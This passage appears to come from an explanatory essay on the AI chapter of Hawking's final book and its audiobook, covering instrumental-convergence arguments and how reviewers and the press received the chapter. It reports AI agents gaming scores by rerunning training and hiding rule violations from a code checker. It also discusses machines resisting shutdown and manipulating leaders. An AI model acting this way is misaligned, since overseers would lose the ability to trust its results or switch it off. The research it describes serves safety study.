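Many scientists have objected that this argument confuses intelligence with ambition. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), wrote that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself" and asked why clever robots would want to depose their masters. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI never had to evolve and so never acquired a survival instinct.

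Hawking agreed with much of this. He told a biologist on Reddit that we should not expect AI to have the goals of evolved creatures, and that a designed system could in principle have any goals. Omohundro's argument starts from the same premise, so the objection doesn't refute it. The paperclip machine has no instinct to survive and no wish to rule anyone. It protects itself only because it can't make paperclips if it no longer exists.

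Wilks asked why a superintelligence should keep a fixed goal when people change theirs with circumstances. Omohundro would answer that a system judges any change to its goal by the goal it has now, so the change looks bad. This argument works for an ideal maximiser, but experiments are needed to find out whether real AI systems are so single-minded. People can also train these systems, whereas the ants in Hawking's analogy have no influence over the people who flood their anthill.

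In experiments, models have pursued things their makers didn't intend. In Epoch AI's test, Owen and Bye wanted two models to find a better training method, but both reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. The models' transcripts show that they recognised this would falsely inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, the behaviour is closer to that of Hawking's builder than to that of a Hollywood robot, though nothing in it suggests a drive to survive.

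Other researchers are using AI to reduce such failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five AI agents to work on ten failures, including deception, gaming a measure of success, and power seeking, which is close to what Omohundro had in mind. For up to 48 hours, the agents proposed training methods, tried them on small models and built on the best. Their methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

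The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning AI method was the best of about 150. The agents cheated in 2.4% of their 1,601 runs, sometimes by hiding a rule violation from the program that checked their code.

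This is encouraging for failures that someone already knows how to measure, but a superintelligence might fail in ways nobody has a test for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-run safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, leaving everyone confident in an unsafe system.

### Pulling the plug

The chapter closes with the question of whether we could just pull the plug on an AI. Hawking answers with a joke in which people ask a computer whether there is a God, and it replies "There is now" and fuses the plug.

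The joke almost certainly comes from "Answer", a very short 1954 story by the American science-fiction writer Fredric Brown. In it, engineers connect all the computers on ninety-six billion planets and ask the same question. The machine answers that there is a God now, and when a man jumps for the switch, a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. Hawking told a version with the lightning on John Oliver's television show in 2014. He doesn't credit Brown in the chapter.

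The joke contains a serious claim, that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would anticipate being unplugged. This follows from Omohundro's argument, since a machine that is switched off achieves nothing. Alan Turing was less worried about this. In a 1951 passage that Wilks quotes, he supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though he thought we would still feel humbled.

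A real machine could not summon lightning to stop people switching it off, but it might persuade its owners to leave it running. Hawking imagines AI "out-manipulating human leaders". A reply to Hawking in The Conversation suggested that computer systems could become so fast, with such small components, that they would be hard to turn off even if they were not consciously taking control. Hawking's other example works less well. He remarks that a kill switch didn't help the scientists aboard the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but the last surviving astronaut does disconnect the computer HAL after it has killed the others.

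The joke also fits badly with the ant analogy. A computer that declares itself God has an ego, as does the AI that Hawking fears could "develop a will of its own". Yet a few paragraphs after that warning, he says the real risk "isn't malice but competence". The two claims are compatible if "will" means only a goal that conflicts with ours. But a machine developing its own will is a different problem from people giving it a careless goal. More careful design might prevent the careless goal, but it would help less if the machine later developed new goals. Hawking never says which problem he expects, probably because the "will" comes from his Cambridge speech and the ant analogy from Reddit.

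## How listeners and the press received the recording and its AI chapter

Reviewers liked the recording and hardly mentioned AI. AudioFile reviewed it in December 2018 and gave it an Earphones Award, the magazine's prize for audiobooks it considers exceptional. The reviewer called Whishaw's voice "as graceful as Hawking's writing" and his delivery "warm, inviting, and wise", and mentioned the risks of AI once, in a list of the questions Hawking answers.

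Library Journal, which helps American librarians decide what to buy, found the book "ably read" and suggested it as an introduction to *A Brief History of Time*. It also warned that the recording takes too much concentration for casual listening. Its review doesn't mention AI.

AudioFile's blog post *The Thrill of Knowing Stuff (in Five Audiobooks)* recommends the recording for Whishaw's "gentle clear voice". The writer first expresses worry about computers when discussing the next book on the list, Yuval Noah Harari's *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*. No reviewer asks whether a warm and inviting voice suits a warning that machines might supersede humans.

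The Earphones Award is the only prize the recording certainly won. Audiobook Store's *Brief Answers to the Big Questions Audiobook* also says that Booklist, the American Library Association's review magazine, chose it as one of the best audiobooks of the year. But that claim comes from a retailer rather than from Booklist, and the same list of "awards" includes an Amazon sales ranking. The recording does not appear in Penguin Random House's *Our 17 Finalists for 2019 Audie Awards* (2019), so it was apparently not a finalist for an Audie, the American audiobook industry's main award.

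### What listeners noticed

The public ratings are weak evidence of how listeners received the recording. Audiobook Store's five-star rating comes from one person, who left it in October 2022. AudiobooksNow, another shop, lists 61 ratings. Users of Hardcover, a site for tracking one's reading, gave the book an average of 4.2 across 107 ratings, but many of them presumably read it in print. The AudiobooksNow and Hardcover counts are undated.

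A customer on Audible's American page liked a narrator who "speaks very clearly and calmly", and one on Audible's page for the British edition heard "a clean and tender voice". Several people enjoyed the clips of Hawking himself, and Lucy Hawking's afterword brought one listener almost to tears. The main complaint was repetition, which was also Durrani's main complaint about the printed book. One listener who knew Hawking's earlier books said this one "hashed over the same concepts several times".

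Listeners disagreed about how hard the audiobook was to follow, roughly in line with Library Journal's assessment. One listener who was new to Hawking found it "not an easy listen" for anyone unfamiliar with physics, while another, who had a physics degree, called it "a really easy listen". The AI chapter requires almost no knowledge of physics, so it is probably one of the easier parts.

Only one of the fifteen comments shown first on the two Audible pages mentions AI. In it, a British customer who finished the recording in a day remembers the question of whether AI might "develop a will of its own".

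### The Sunday Times extract

The AI warnings reached many more people through newspapers. On 14 October 2018, two days before publication, the Sunday Times printed an extract that included them, and other outlets quoted it for the rest of the week.

In a 2018 Washington Times column, Cheryl Chumley summed up the book's message as "artificially intelligent beings will soon rule". "Soon" is Chumley's word; the chapter says that computers will probably overtake humans within a century. But Chumley did understand what Hawking meant by competence, and gave the example of an AI system that has to keep a family safe and locks them in the house, which meets the goal perfectly and involves no malice.

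Much of the extract came from Hawking's Cambridge speech and Reddit answers, but the press treated it as a new posthumous message. The Sri Lankan Sunday Observer's *Hawking's future* (2018) called it his "final essay" and described most of its predictions as fairly certain to come true "within our lifetime", though Hawking had made no such claim about AI.

Several headlines were about genetically engineered "superhumans", a topic from elsewhere in the book, rather than AI. Reisinger (2018), in *'Self-Designed Evolution.' Stephen Hawking Feared the Rise of Genetically Modified Superhumans*, reported the same extract for Fortune and did not mention AI. Hawking expected people, especially rich people, to use gene editing to make humans more intelligent.

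Hawking had been giving editors versions of the AI story since 2014, so they may have felt that they had already run it. But he had been predicting superhumans in lectures since the 1990s. He was also more definite about superhumans, saying he was "sure" that people would learn to modify intelligence this century, whereas he said only that AI "could" turn against us.

At the London launch on 15 October, the audience heard a message in Hawking's own voice. In it, he said that education and science were in danger, and described Donald Trump's presidency and Brexit as part of "a global revolt against experts". The National's *Stephen Hawking warns of dangers to science in posthumous message* led with this. Further down, it quoted the chapter's claim that a superintelligence would be "either the best or the worst thing" in human history.

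### A grave warning or an optimist's book

The American publisher's description of the book, which Audible reprints, quotes the news site Quartz as saying that Hawking "pulls no punches" about machines taking over, and CNN as calling his final message hopeful.

Business Insider India's *Stephen Hawking feared intelligent machines could destroy humans with weapons* (2018) presents Hawking's view of AI as a grave warning. The full headline adds that these are weapons "we cannot even understand", a phrase from the 2014 article, where Hawking and his three co-authors introduced it with "One can imagine".

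The report is fairer than its headline. It includes Hawking's hope that AI might help end disease and poverty, and his advice that "we must not fear change". It also reproduces two problems caused by the chapter's editing. It repeats without comment the odd claim that automation could bring more economic equality. And, like the chapter, it is unclear about when to take precautions, because it presents protecting people from computers as something the intelligence explosion would make necessary.

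Reviewers of the whole book mostly found Hawking optimistic. In *'Brief Answers To The Big Questions' Is Stephen Hawking's Parting Gift* (2018), a review for the American broadcaster NPR, the physicist Marcelo Gleiser wrote that Hawking's "optimism permeates every page". According to Gleiser, Hawking believed, "even if not without worry", that we would get on well with intelligent machines and work with them to improve our future. In Physics World, Durrani called the book "optimistic, upbeat and visionary", and summarized the AI chapter's advice as being to embrace the prospect but "plan carefully for any unwanted side effects".

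In *Parting Shots*, a review for the American engineering educators' magazine Prism, Tatu even suggested that AI was one key to Hawking's optimism. Tatu wrote that Hawking had signed a 2015 resolution about the dangers of AI, yet helped launch the Leverhulme Centre a year later. If Tatu means the 2015 open letter, Hawking had not changed his mind, because both the letter and his speech at the centre combined hope with caution.

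In the chapter, Hawking warns that creating AI might be the last event in human history "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". The frightening headlines leave out that condition. Gleiser more or less assumes that we will learn, though Hawking never says so. Durrani reports Hawking's advice correctly but makes the stakes sound small, since the risks include the end of human history.

A passage about fire supports the graver reading. Hawking says that people burned themselves repeatedly, then invented the fire extinguisher. With nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI, he wants us to plan ahead and get things right the first time, because "it may be the only chance we ...". He is hopeful that people can do this but doesn't think it will happen by itself.

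Abigail Higgins's review for Vox came closest to an accurate reading. She wrote that the book seems at first to say we're doomed, but that underneath is a faith that human wisdom and innovation will prevent the worst. This describes the book as a whole better than the AI chapter, where Hawking asks us to make sure that wisdom wins but doesn't say how likely that is. Reviewers and news reports disagreed partly because Gleiser and Durrani were weighing all ten chapters, including a rousing last one, while the news reports picked out the most alarming lines.

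### Did Hawking know what he was talking about?

Brooks admired the chapters on physics but thought Hawking's remarks about AI "curiously prosaic". He quoted the statement that AI will open up advances in every area but "will also bring dangers", and the "odd truism" that a brain connected to the internet would have all of Wikipedia to draw on. Those sentences are dull, but Brooks doesn't mention the livelier passages about ants and the intelligence explosion.

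Mind Matters' *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* (2018) took up Brooks's complaint and offered the explanation that Hawking and other famous people worried about AI did not understand the subject. Mind Matters belongs to a centre that promotes "human exceptionalism", the view that people are fundamentally unlike machines and animals. The article argued that nobody knows what it would take to make a machine intelligent, because nobody understands even animal intelligence, and that we "cannot by definition" design anything more intelligent than ourselves.

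Mind Matters doesn't give a definition of intelligence that would have that result, and it is hard to see which one would. It appeals to "Levin's Law", which it states as the rule that no combination of random and deterministic processing can increase mutual information, roughly how much you can learn about one thing from another. But an AI system can take in new data and run experiments, as people do, so it isn't limited to what it starts with.

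The science writer Charles Seife made a better objection in his biography *Hawking Hawking*. James Gleick quotes it in his 2021 review for the New York Review of Books. In Seife's view, decades of relativity and particle physics gave Hawking no "special insight into the nature of artificial intelligence", yet he still spoke about such subjects "as if he were representing scientific consensus". Gleick adds that Hawking's words seemed to come from an oracle because he spoke so little and with such difficulty.

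Seife is right about the physics. A partial reply is that Hawking's main points didn't rest on his own expertise. He had Russell as a co-author in 2014, credited Omohundro on Reddit, and signed the 2015 open letter alongside leading AI researchers. The reply is only partial because the letter was about research priorities, and signing it didn't commit anyone to believing in dangerous superintelligence. LeCun signed it and later argued against that fear.

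The chapter strengthens Seife's complaint because it leaves out Hawking's co-authors, Omohundro's argument and the admission that AI researchers had no consensus about timing. A listener hears only a famous physicist speaking on his own authority and cannot tell how much came from specialists.

According to Business Insider India, the chapter lists Bill Gates, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as people who share Hawking's concerns about AI. That was true in 2015, but The Washington Times pointed out that by the time the book appeared, Gates had said "we shouldn't panic" about AI and Wozniak had said it "doesn't scare me at all". Gates could still have been concerned, but Wozniak's remark contradicts the chapter, and the editors should have caught the discrepancy.

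Reviewers also disagreed about whether the book contained anything new. Book Marks, a website that collects reviews, quotes one from The Independent saying that Hawking answered "few, if any" of the questions for the first time here. He had indeed answered the AI chapter's question before. In The Washington Post, Kitty Ferguson, a Hawking biographer, felt that the book "put to rest concerns" about a mishmash of recycled material, and she singled out the chapters on time travel and the future. Book Marks rated the overall reception "Positive", based on eight reviews.

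### Sales, the short edition and later headlines

In September 2019, less than a year after the book's publication, John Murray Press' *John Murray Acquires British and Commonwealth Rights* reported sales of more than 1.5 million copies worldwide, over 600,000 of them in John Murray's own editions, and more than 45 translated editions. The announcement gives no sales figure for the recording, and the British audiobook came out under the Hodder & Stoughton name, so the 600,000 may not include it.

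Readers on the website Goodreads made the book a finalist for their 2018 science and technology prize, according to Penguin Random House's *More Than 70 of Our Books are Finalists*. The book isn't among the winners listed in Penguin Random House's *Four of Our Books Win 2018 Goodreads Choice Awards*.

The publisher released the AI chapter separately on 1 September 2022 as a £5.99 paperback, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* There is also an ebook, but apparently no separate recording, so anyone who wants to listen to the chapter still needs the full audiobook. The timing was lucky, because ChatGPT appeared three months later and many people began to ask the title's question for the first time.

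News sites still publish stories about Hawking's warnings on AI. On 26 September 2026 InoSMI, a Russian site that translates foreign journalism, carried an article from the British entertainment site LADbible under a headline about Hawking's eerie prophecy starting to come true. In another version of the headline, the prophecy is his "last warning". The article's tags include the BBC and Wired, which had both interviewed Hawking about AI, but they don't include the book, so the warning may well be the one from 2014. The headline of Bored Panda's undated *Stephen Hawking Had Issued A Terrifying Warning About Unchecked AI* adds that we "can't ignore" the warning anymore.

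In the chapter, Hawking describes something he wanted people to prevent and thought they still could, so "prophecy" is the wrong word for it.
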